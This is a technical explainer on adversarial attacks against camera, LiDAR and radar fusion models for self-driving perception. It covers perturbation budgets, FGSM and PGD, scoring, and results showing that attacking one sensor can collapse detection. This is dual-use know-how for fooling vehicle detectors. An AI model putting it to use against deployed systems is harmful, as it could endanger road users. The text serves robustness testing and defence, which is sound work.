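# Single-Sensor and Multi-Sensor Adversarial Attacks on Models That Fuse Several Sensors

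## How perception models combine sensors and how adversarial perturbations work

A perception model turns raw sensor readings from a vehicle or robot into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they move. Self-driving vehicles usually carry several kinds of sensor, and a fusion model combines their readings into one prediction. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, often very small, change to those readings that makes the prediction wrong. An attacker can change a fusion model's readings from only one sensor (a single-sensor attack) or from two or more together (a joint attack). Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most target a camera, a LiDAR or a radar in isolation, while only a few examine the fusion itself.

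### What each sensor delivers

Suppose a car is standing in the lane 50 m ahead of a self-driving vehicle. The network's input depends on the vehicle's sensors, so this example uses figures from nuScenes, a dataset on which researchers still test fusion models in 2026. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars.

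A camera produces a grid of 1600 by 900 pixels with three colour values each, or 4.32 million numbers between 0 and 255. These values capture the car's outline, colour and brake lights but not its distance, which the network has to infer from appearance.

LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of (x, y, z) positions. The LiDAR in the nuScenes dataset turns 20 times a second and produces up to 1.4 million points a second, or at most 70,000 per turn. Each point is accurate to about 2 cm. Few points land on any one object. Caesar and colleagues counted up to 12,000 on an object 3 m away and at most 100 on one at 80 m.

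Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and, through the Doppler effect, speed. It has a longer range than LiDAR and is less affected by fog and rain, but its returns are sparser and less precise in position. An object 50 m away produces at most about 10 returns.

A detector produces a list of boxes from such inputs. Each box usually has a position, size and orientation in 3D, a class label and a confidence score, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes for LiDAR. The correct output for the example scene is one box, 50 m ahead, labeled "car".

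### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' readings before the network extracts any features from them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built such a detector in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They projected the LiDAR points onto the camera image and filled the gaps with the depth of the nearest point. Each pixel then had red, green and blue values, a depth, and its distance from the LiDAR point that supplied the depth. An ordinary image detector processed this five-channel image, so its first layer received the stationary car's paint colour and its 50 m depth together. This works only if the sensors are precisely calibrated, because a small misalignment assigns the car's depth to the road beside it.

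In middle fusion each sensor first has a network of its own, a feature extractor, which converts the readings into a more compact set of learned numbers called features. A further network joins the features and makes the prediction. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, write such a model as

$$f(x) = h(g_1(x_1), g_2(x_2), \dots, g_k(x_k)),$$

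where $x_i$ is the input from sensor $i$, $g_i$ its feature extractor and $h$ the joining network. The features often meet on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground seen from above, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as the workhorse of current practice. Camera features and LiDAR features of the example car end up in the same cell of the grid, 50 m ahead. Most recent camera-radar models use middle fusion, according to Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*.

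Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor, then merges the results. A typical rule projects the LiDAR detector's 3D box into the image and measures its overlap with the camera detector's box. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the two boxes count as the same object. An engineer can replace one detector without retraining the other.

Researchers use these labels loosely, so when comparing robustness claims it is safer to check what each model combines, and at which stage, than to rely on its label. Wang and colleagues call one model "late", but it extracts features separately, concatenates them and passes them to a shared output stage, which makes it a middle-fusion model by the definitions above. PointPainting, a method that attaches image-derived class scores to each LiDAR point, usually counts as early fusion, but the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that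 some place it between early and middle.

### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

Training uses a loss function, whose value grows as the prediction moves away from the correct answer $y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and adjust the input to increase the loss. For a camera image, that gradient has 4.32 million entries, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

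An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that the attacker picks this way, within a limit. Wang and colleagues write the problem for $n$ sensors as

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1, \dots, x_n+\delta_n),\, y\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i,$$

with $\delta_i = 0$ for every sensor the attacker leaves alone. One nonzero $\delta_i$ makes a single-sensor attack, several make a joint attack. The number $\epsilon_i$ is the perturbation budget for sensor $i$, in colour levels for an image and in metres for LiDAR points, which are not directly comparable units. A detector's loss has several parts, so the attacker must also choose what to go after. Wang and colleagues aimed at the part that scores box position and size.

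The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the perturbation's size. The two most common in the literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit of 2 on the camera image lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts the total change, which the attacker can spread over many values or concentrate in a few. Shifting all 4.32 million values by 2 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 4,160. An ℓ2 limit of that size would also allow the attacker to turn 88 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. A robustness figure is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the norm and the limit.

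How an attacker finds the perturbation depends on their access to the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much, but testers assume they do to examine the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. They may still be able to estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, or they can craft the perturbation on a substitute model, and it may transfer to the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

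### FGSM and PGD on a single input

For small changes the loss behaves roughly like a linear function: the rise is the sum, over all input values, of gradient entry times change. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest rise comes from moving every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

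$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Under an ℓ2 limit, the best linear step is the gradient scaled to length $\epsilon$. In either case, the attacker clips the result to valid readings, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes affect a model's output so much. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the sign attack moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$ even though the limit on each value stays the same, and an image has millions of values.

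Real networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so a gradient computed at the start can mislead over the length of a full step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps. After each one the attacker recomputes the gradient, and a projection, written $\Pi$, pulls the input back inside the budget wherever it has strayed out:

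$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

A toy case with two pixels shows the difference. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to their brightness, each limited to 2 levels either way, and let the margin, the lead of "car" over its nearest rival, be $3 - 2u - v + 1.2uv$. The loss rises as the margin falls, and the attack succeeds once the margin is negative. At the start the margin falls in both $u$ and $v$, so FGSM raises both by 2. The product term then works against the attacker, and the margin ends at 1.8, still "car". PGD with steps of 1 goes differently:

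| Step | u | v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −3.8 |

After the first step, the slope for $v$ has changed sign, so the attack starts moving $v$ in the opposite direction. From the third step on, the projection holds $u$ at its limit of 2. With the same budget, PGD makes the model miss the car and FGSM does not, so a tester who ran only FGSM would have called this model robust.

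*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. They started it from random points inside the budget and found that the loss levelled off after a few steps. For a handful of test images they repeated this from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small image classifiers, and they did not rule out isolated points with higher loss that gradients fail to reach, so a PGD result is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do within the budget.

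### How testers score the damage

Testers usually report a metric on both clean and attacked inputs and compare the two values. For classification, the metric is accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly.

Detection needs more measures, because a detector can miss real objects or report ones that aren't there. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes of lower confidence normally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes. These scores all depend on what counts as a match. The older KITTI driving benchmark requires a car's box to overlap the true one by 70%, measured as shared area or volume divided by combined area or volume. On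 nuScenes, the centres must lie within a set distance on the ground, and mAP also averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. If an attack pushes the example car's box 3 m sideways, the box fails at the first three limits but still counts as a match at 4 m.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, e_j)\big)\Big].$$

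The five errors $e_j$ concern position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as "parked". Caesar and colleagues reported an mAP of 0.305 for PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, with errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. The bracket is therefore 1.525 + 3.00, and NDS is 0.453. The camera detector MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 0.304, but an NDS of only 0.384, mainly because its position and velocity estimates were less accurate. Its velocity error was 1.55 m/s, and the formula counts anything above 1 as 1, so a perturbation that made its velocity estimates far worse would leave its NDS unchanged. Because of the formula's weights, a fall of 10 points in mAP alone lowers NDS by only 5 points.

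Mean absolute depth error, the average gap between estimated and true distance, measures the accuracy of models that estimate a distance for each pixel. Many papers also report the root mean square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily. For errors of 1, 1 and 10 m, the mean absolute error is 4.0 m and the root mean square error is 5.8 m.

Collision rate is the share of test drives, usually simulated, in which the vehicle hits something. It covers perception, planning and control together, and Khan and colleagues describe how a perception error can lead to sudden braking or a crash. It comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it depends heavily on the planner and the chosen scenarios. It also doesn't count an emergency stop on an empty road for a car that isn't there.

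### The expectation that clean sensors will outvote a corrupted one

Engineers add sensors partly for safety. Caesar and colleagues report the view that several modalities provide redundancy even "in the face of sabotage", and the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists robustness to partial sensor failure as an advantage of late fusion. Yang and colleagues give a testable version of this expectation, in which a model with $k$ redundant inputs should still predict correctly from the remaining $k-1$ when someone corrupts one. For example, if an attacker erases a car from the camera image, LiDAR points still outline its rear and radar still detects a stationary object at 50 m, so the model should still detect the car from the two clean sensors.

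Early and middle fusion combine the sensors' values using learned weights rather than a vote, so whether the clean values outweigh the perturbed ones is an empirical question. NIST describes the evidence as mixed, with some papers finding a degree of resilience in multimodal models and others breaking them by attacking all modalities at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked challenges.

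Much of the older support for the expectation came from tests with random faults, such as camera dropout, a blurred lens or sensor noise. These tests estimate a model's average performance over the faults the testers chose, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change. In the linear model above, random shifts of $\pm\epsilon$ mostly cancel, so their typical combined effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the sign attack's effect grows with $n$. With 4.32 million colour values of equal weight, the attack is about 2,000 times stronger than random noise of the same size.

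Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in an early experiment on handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Yang and colleagues noted that earlier experiments on multimodal robustness had tried only corruptions such as dropout and blur. Zhou and colleagues were still using such corruptions in 2026, when they tested five camera-radar models with blur, lens distortion and altered radar points, none of them computed from a gradient. They concluded that fusion does not guarantee robustness, and the failures they recorded support this. But where a model held up, it is still unknown how it would fare against a perturbation chosen with its own gradient.

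## Setting perturbation limits that can be compared across sensors

Before attacking a fusion model, a tester has to decide which sensors' readings the attacker may change, where in each reading, and by how much. These decisions determine much of the result. A tester who allows large shifts of the LiDAR points but only tiny changes to the image will probably find that the LiDAR is more vulnerable.

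### Which sensors, where and how much

The full maximisation problem of Wang and colleagues covers all three decisions. The set $\mathcal{I}$ lists the sensors under attack, the limit $\epsilon_i$ fixes how much reading $i$ may change, and the mask $m_i$, an array of ones and zeros, marks where the attacker may change it. The model receives $x_i + \delta_i \odot m_i$ from each attacked sensor, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the clean $x_i$ from the rest. A vehicle with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar allows seven choices of $\mathcal{I}$: each sensor alone, each pair, and all three together.

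Wang and colleagues used one mask that covered the whole input and another that covered only the bounding boxes of cars, to roughly approximate physical attacks on real objects. A car that fills 100 by 60 pixels of a nuScenes image accounts for 18,000 of its 4.32 million colour values. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 2 levels, a perturbation confined to that box can have an ℓ2 norm of up to about 268, compared with about 4,160 for the full image. Two studies can therefore report the same $\epsilon$ but test very different attacks if their masks differ.

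The tester also has to choose the processing stage at which the limit applies. Wang and colleagues moved the LiDAR points in space, which in turn changed the depth map. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, perturbs the range image when it tests segmentation models, which label every part of a scan. The range image is the network's input, a grid with one row per laser beam. If the cells hold distances, this perturbation can only move a return nearer or farther along its beam, whereas Wang and colleagues' attack can also move it sideways.

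Preprocessing can also remove part of a perturbation before it reaches the network. Wang and colleagues found that the detector AVOD, which turns LiDAR points into a bird's-eye-view map, was much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than their models that use depth maps. They attribute the difference to the bird's-eye-view map preserving each point's shift in full, whereas the projection and interpolation used to make a depth map partly smooth the shift out.

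### Why colour levels and metres do not compare

For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues limited perturbations to 2 colour levels for the camera and 0.3 m for the LiDAR. Because the units differ, the increase in loss per colour level can't be compared directly with the increase per metre.

Suppose that the loss of some model rises by 0.05 for each colour level of camera perturbation and by 2 for each metre of LiDAR perturbation. The answer then depends on the units:

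| Camera unit | LiDAR unit | Camera sensitivity | LiDAR sensitivity | Looks more sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (0 to 255) | Metre | 0.05 | 2 | LiDAR, 40 times |
| Level (0 to 255) | Centimetre | 0.05 | 0.02 | Camera, 2.5 times |
| Full range (0 to 1) | Metre | 12.75 | 2 | Camera, 6 times |
| Full range (0 to 1) | Centimetre | 12.75 | 0.02 | Camera, 640 times |

The model and the data are the same in all four rows. Switching from metres to centimetres is enough to reverse the ranking.

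Once the limits are fixed, the comparison no longer depends on the choice of units. The camera attack raises the loss by 0.1 at a limit of 2 levels, and the LiDAR attack raises it by 0.6 at a limit of 0.3 m, or equivalently 30 cm. But these results show that the LiDAR is the weaker side only if 0.3 m is a fair match for 2 levels, which the calculation does not establish.

The same problem can arise within a single sensor's pipeline, because many models standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. In *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, Ma (2026) attacked models that predict the next day's direction of the gold price from two images of the same market data. Ma set the limit $\epsilon$ on the raw pixels and converted it to $\epsilon/\sigma$ for standardised inputs. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a raw limit of 2/255 becomes 8/255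 after standardisation. Applying 2/255 to the standardised input without this conversion would limit the raw change to 0.5/255, or half a colour level.

Zhou and colleagues measure camera attacks by the size of a blur kernel or a focal length, and radar attacks by the percentage of depth error or of points added or removed. They test low, moderate and high settings of each family of camera attack, but do not compare the numbers between families. They still conclude that radar attacks matter less than camera attacks. That conclusion relies on a way to convert between the two kinds of measure, for example between a blur kernel of size 75 and a depth error of 200%, which nobody has set.

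Testers need a way to convert perturbation limits between sensors when they rank sensors against each other or let them share one perturbation budget. Ma needed no conversion to compare a single-view model fairly with a two-view model, because the attacks on both models used the same view and the same limit.

### Ways to put sensors on one scale

The usual way to compare perturbations across sensors is to divide the norm of each sensor's perturbation by a reference amount $s_i$, which gives a unitless size $a_i = \|\delta_i\|/s_i$, but choosing $s_i$ is difficult.

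A simple choice is to limit changes to the same fraction of each input's full range. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 16/256 to all three inputs of their KITTI detector, a camera image and two depth maps. In the image, this is 16 brightness levels. If a depth map's full scale represents 80 m, the same limit allows a change of 5 m, which is longer than most cars. For other tasks, they set a separate limit for each type of input, allowing 8/256 for video frames, 0.8 for audio and one replaced word per sentence for text.

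*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applied the same limits, from 2/255 to 8/255, to images, video, event-camera data, point clouds, thermal images and audio, and described audio and point clouds as especially vulnerable. For point clouds, the physical shift that a limit allows depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If a car 4.5 m long has length 1 in the model's coordinates, a limit of 2/255 allows a shift of 3.5 cm, but if the car has length 2, the same limit allows only 1.8 cm.

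Another option is to limit each perturbation to a fraction of the signal's norm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, set $\epsilon_i = \lambda\|x_i\|$ and tested with $\lambda$ at 0.2 and 0.5. They applied the limit to the features that encoders extract, because some inputs, such as tabular medical records, have no well-defined limit. A perturbed feature vector, however, need not correspond to any reading a sensor could produce. When they applied the same limit to raw inputs, they accepted that the perturbed inputs might fall outside a modality's natural bounds.

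The norm of a raw input also depends on factors that have little to do with vulnerability. A bright image has a larger norm than a dark one, so the attacker gets a larger budget by day than by night. LiDAR coordinates are measured from the vehicle, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ applied point by point, a point 10 m away may move 10 cm and a point 50 m away 50 cm.

Research on tabular data faces the same difficulty, since a table may hold both ages and incomes. *CaFA* (2025) uses a standardised ℓ∞ distance for this reason. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) argues that differences of scale compromise the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and counts the changed features instead. Counting removes the units, but a pixel that changes by 1 level then counts as much as one that changes by 255. It also gives a pixel the same weight as a radar return, although ten pixels are a tiny fraction of an image of 1.44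 million, while ten returns may be all that the radar receives from a car 50 m away.

Control engineers have long measured sensor attacks in multiples of sensor noise. Their chi-squared detector takes the residual $r$, the difference between what the sensors measured and what a model of the system predicted, and computes

$$z = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residual in normal operation. If the errors are independent, $z$ is the sum of squared residuals, each in units of its own standard deviation. An alarm goes off when $z$ exceeds a threshold. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) points out that the normalisation makes the choice of threshold independent of the system, and *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) adds that the threshold caps what an attacker can do without detection.

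In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) moved LiDAR points by up to 10 cm. They called such changes plausible even without an attacker, partly because LiDAR sensors inevitably make range errors. The nuScenes LiDAR is accurate to 2 cm, so the 10 cm limit is five times its noise.

Scaling perturbation limits to sensor noise gives the least precise sensor the largest allowance. If a radar's position error is 50 cm and a LiDAR's is 2 cm, an attacker may move radar points 25 times as far as LiDAR points. A noise-scaled limit on each value also ignores how many values change. Shifting one colour value by one standard deviation looks harmless, but shifting all 4.32 million doubles the expected $z$, the sum of squared deviations from the predicted values in units of standard deviation, from 4.32 to 8.64 million. Chance alone moves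 $z$ by only about 3,000, so a detector that could predict the clean image would immediately flag the change. No such prediction exists for a street scene, so the noise scale is better justified for a speed or position sensor than for a camera.

These scales give different comparisons of the limits that Wang and colleagues chose. The table below assumes a typical brightness of 128 levels, camera noise of 2 levels, LiDAR noise of 2 cm and a LiDAR range of 100 m.

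| Scale | Camera, 2 levels | LiDAR, 0.3 m | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of full range | 0.8% | 0.3% | Camera |
| Fraction of norm, points 50 m away | 1.6% | 0.6% | Camera |
| Fraction of norm, points 10 m away | 1.6% | 3.0% | LiDAR |
| Multiples of noise | 1 | 15 | LiDAR |

A tester can avoid such assumptions by choosing limits that do equal damage to single-sensor detectors. The tester raises the limits for a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector separately until each loses, say, half its mAP, then uses those two limits on the fusion model. Any remaining difference between the camera and LiDAR attacks comes from how the model combines its sensors. This method cannot show that one sensor is more fragile than another, because the limits are chosen to cancel that difference. The limits also depend on the two reference detectors, so an unusually brittle LiDAR detector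 would give the LiDAR attacker a tiny limit.

Wang and colleagues halved the LiDAR limit to 0.15 m for adversarial training of AVOD because that model was so vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. This may be sensible for training, but a limit that is lowered for weaker models can't be used to measure how weak they are.

The remaining option is to measure perturbations by what they would cost a real attacker. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces distances with costs, which can be in dollars, can differ between raising and lowering a value, and can add up across features. Work on vehicles uses similar reasoning, though usually without a price. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) targets the camera because attackers can perturb images more easily, using affordable printed patches. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) studies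 LiDAR spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false returns to the sensor, and uses the capability of the attack equipment instead of a norm as the main constraint.

The cost of an attack is the measure closest to the risk a manufacturer cares about, but it changes with equipment and skill, so a robustness figure based on it goes out of date. Costs also can't always be added up sensor by sensor. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used a single object on a car's roof that altered both the image and the point cloud. Adding up a separate cost for each sensor would count that object twice.

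None of these scales suits every purpose. A claim that one sensor is weaker deserves more trust if it holds on two of them, such as noise and cost, than if it rests on only one.

### Shapes of budget

Once each perturbation has a scaled size $a_i$, the tester still has to say how the sizes combine. Take 2 colour levels and 10 cm as the reference amounts for a camera and a LiDAR, so that each counts as 1:

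| Budget | Condition | Largest even split |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caps | Every $a_i \le 1$ | 2 levels and 10 cm |
| Shared sum | $\sum_i a_i \le 1$ | 1 level and 5 cm |
| Shared sum of squares | $\sum_i a_i^2 \le 1$ | 1.4 levels and 7 cm |
| Number of sensors | At most $k$ of the $a_i$ above 0, each at most 1 | None if $k=1$ |
| Interventions over time | Changes at no more than $K$ moments, within caps | 2 levels and 10 cm, $K$ times |

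Separate caps for each sensor suit attackers whose work on one sensor doesn't reduce what they can do to another. Wang and colleagues used separate caps, and so did *MMCert* (2024), which limits the number of changed elements in each modality.

Under a shared budget, perturbing the camera more leaves less for the LiDAR. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set such a budget by giving each modality a weight $w_i$, requiring the weights to sum to 1, and capping each perturbation at $w_i\epsilon_i$. A tester can also combine a shared budget with individual caps. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, limited both the total change to an input and the change to each value, so that the attacker could not concentrate the perturbation on a few values. Similarly, if sensors share a budget of 1 and each is capped at 0.7, an attacker must perturb at least two sensors to use the whole budget.

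A shared sum of squares treats all the sensors' values as one long vector and limits its ℓ2 norm. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) measures robustness this way, as the shortest distance to a wrong answer over two modalities together. *SAGG* (2026) proves that a prediction cannot change as long as

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i L_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{margin},$$

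where $L_i$ bounds how fast the model's scores can change per unit of perturbation on modality $i$.

Without a common scale, the second square root adds squared colour levels to squared metres. Suppose that $L_i$ is 0.05 per level for a camera and 2 per metre for a LiDAR, and that half the margin is 0.2. If LiDAR perturbations are measured in metres, the guarantee covers a combined perturbation of 0.1, which allows a tenth of a colour level on the camera alone or 10 cm on the LiDAR alone. If they are measured in centimetres, it covers 3.7, which allows 3.7 levels or 3.7 cm. Both guarantees are valid for the same model, but the first covers almost no change to the camera image.

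Limiting an attacker to changing at most $k$ sensors reflects the idea that independent sensors rarely fail together. The single-source attack of Yang and colleagues is the case $k=1$, where the attacker may change any one modality, up to that modality's own limit.

Limits over time matter because a vehicle perceives a stream of readings, and an attacker may be able to interfere only now and then. Such limits can cap the number of moments at which the attacker acts or the length of a delay. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) left the content of the readings intact and made the camera stream, the LiDAR stream or both arrive up to five frames late. A limit counted in frames allows a longer delay for a LiDAR than for a camera. They note that cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs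 10 to 20, so a one-frame delay is 17 to 33 ms for a camera and 50 to 100 ms for a LiDAR. A car moving at 20 m/s covers at most 0.7 m during a one-frame camera delay and up to 2 m during a one-frame LiDAR delay.

### Single-sensor attacks inside joint attacks

Under separate caps, an attacker who may change both sensors can also choose to leave one of them alone. Every permitted single-sensor attack is therefore a permitted joint attack with one perturbation set to zero, and it follows that

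$$\max_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2} L(x_1+\delta_1,\, x_2+\delta_2) \;\ge\; \max\Big\{\max_{\delta_1} L(x_1+\delta_1,\, x_2),\; \max_{\delta_2} L(x_1,\, x_2+\delta_2)\Big\}.$$

This holds for every model and every input, so an experiment showing that joint attacks are at least as strong as single-sensor attacks under separate caps only confirms what was already certain. The inequality is still useful for checking the attack code. PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum loss, so if the joint attack reaches a clearly lower loss than a single-sensor attack on the same input, the joint search has failed and needs more steps or a better starting point.

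Ma used the same cap per pixel for single-view and joint attacks, and found joint attacks more damaging in most cases. With two views of equal size, this cap allows the joint attacker twice the total change, or 1.4 times as much by the ℓ2 norm. The difference in damage is therefore only partly informative, because it reflects both the larger total change and the effect of attacking the two views together. Comparing joint attacks at 0.5/255 with single-view attacks at 1/255 would make the total change equal. Ma tested both limits, so readers can make that comparison from the published curves.

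A joint attack that is stronger than a single-sensor attack under separate caps can be weaker when both have the same limit on total effort. In the earlier example, a camera attack of 2 levels raises the loss by 0.1 and a LiDAR attack of 0.3 m raises it by 0.6. If each counts as 1 unit and the loss is treated as linear, the joint attack under separate caps raises the loss by 0.7, more than the LiDAR attack alone. If the two sensors must instead share 1 unit evenly, the joint attack raises the loss by only 0.35 under a shared sum and about 0.49 under a shared sum of squares, both less than the LiDAR attack alone. If 1 unit on either sensor raised the loss by 0.6, an even split would raise it by 0.6 under the shared sum, the same as one sensor alone, and by 0.85 under the sum of squares.

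If an attacker can divide a shared perturbation budget freely among sensors, the best joint attack is at least as strong as the best single-sensor attack, because the attacker can still put the whole budget on one sensor. Both attacks have the same total budget, so any gap between them measures how much the attacker gains by spreading the perturbation across sensors.

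## Attacking each sensor alone and reading the results

Attacking one sensor and leaving the others clean is the most direct test of whether clean sensors can compensate for a corrupted one. The attack can be ordinary PGD with the perturbations to the other sensors held at zero. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting a drop in the score.

### The attack and its comparisons

The tester first scores the model on clean data, then attacks one sensor at a time at increasing strengths, from too weak to matter up to the point where the score stops falling. Plotting score against attack strength gives one curve per sensor. The tester needs curves for the supposedly minor sensors too, because a sensor that adds little to accuracy on clean data can still make the model fail when attacked.

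Two more detectors make the curves easier to interpret. The tester trains the first on every sensor except the attacked one and scores it on clean data. The second uses only the attacked sensor, and the tester attacks it under the same limit, with a perturbation computed from that detector's own gradient.

Suppose a camera-LiDAR detector has an AP of 70 on clean data and 40 under a camera attack. A LiDAR-only detector scores 60, and a camera-only detector falls to 10 under the same attack. The fusion model scores 30 points higher than the camera-only detector, so the clean LiDAR has helped. But it scores 20 points lower than the LiDAR-only detector, so the vehicle would detect more cars without the camera. If a paper reports only one of these comparisons, the model can look robust or fragile depending on which one it reports.

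If a curve stays flat, the clean sensors may be compensating for the attacked one. But the model may also make little use of the attacked sensor in normal operation, or the attack may have failed to find a damaging perturbation. To check whether the model uses the sensor, the tester can replace the sensor's readings with those from a different scene. If the score still doesn't change, the model isn't using the sensor. To check whether the attack was too weak, the tester can give PGD more steps, new starting points and a larger perturbation limit. Even a crude attack proves a weakness if it succeeds, but how much a failed attack shows depends on how thoroughly the tester searched.

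### Near-total failure through one input

Yang and colleagues gave each of their models three inputs and attacked one at a time, leaving the other two clean. They used 10-step PGD with full knowledge of the model for every input except text, where they replaced one word per sentence. Their KITTI detector is a middle-fusion model that concatenates features from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of stereo images. They also trained models on every pair of inputs, so each attacked model can be compared with one that never had the attacked input. The table gives average precision for cars at KITTI's medium difficulty.

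| Input attacked | Fusion model, clean | Fusion model, attacked | Model without that input, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| LiDAR depth map | 93.5 | 1.58 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth map | 93.5 | 3.57 | 92.8 |

Leaving out the LiDAR depth map lowers the score by 0.3 points, which is well within the variation between different parts of the validation data, while attacking it lowers the score by almost 92 points. Scores for pedestrians and cyclists are little better, with none above 12.3 under any of the three attacks.

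Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, the tested design closest to a vote, didn't help either. That model scored 93.6 on clean data and 12.6, 3.16 and 3.08 under the three attacks.

A camera-only detector reached a precision of 92.9 on clean data. Adding the two depth maps raised this by 0.6 points but gave an attacker two more inputs to target, and attacking either one could bring precision below 4. The test is artificial in attacking the camera images and the stereo depth map separately. The stereo depth map is made from camera images, so an attacker who altered what the cameras record would probably disturb both inputs.

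The second task was to recognise actions in kitchen videos from the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. Attacking any one of these inputs cut accuracy from 30.2% to 0.0%, while models without the attacked input scored between 21.9% and 25.6%. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 60.8% to 4.0% or less.

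The third task, judging whether a film review is positive or negative, shows why minor inputs need testing. Here chance alone gives 50%.

| Input | Accuracy with this input alone | Fusion accuracy without it | Fusion accuracy when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 59.3% | 78.6% | 56.9% |
| Video | 69.1% | 73.4% | 51.2% |
| Text | 75.2% | 69.8% | 39.5% |

The full model scored 79.8% on clean data. Audio is the least useful of the three inputs, and removing it lowers the score by only 1.2 points, but attacking it lowers the score by 22.9.

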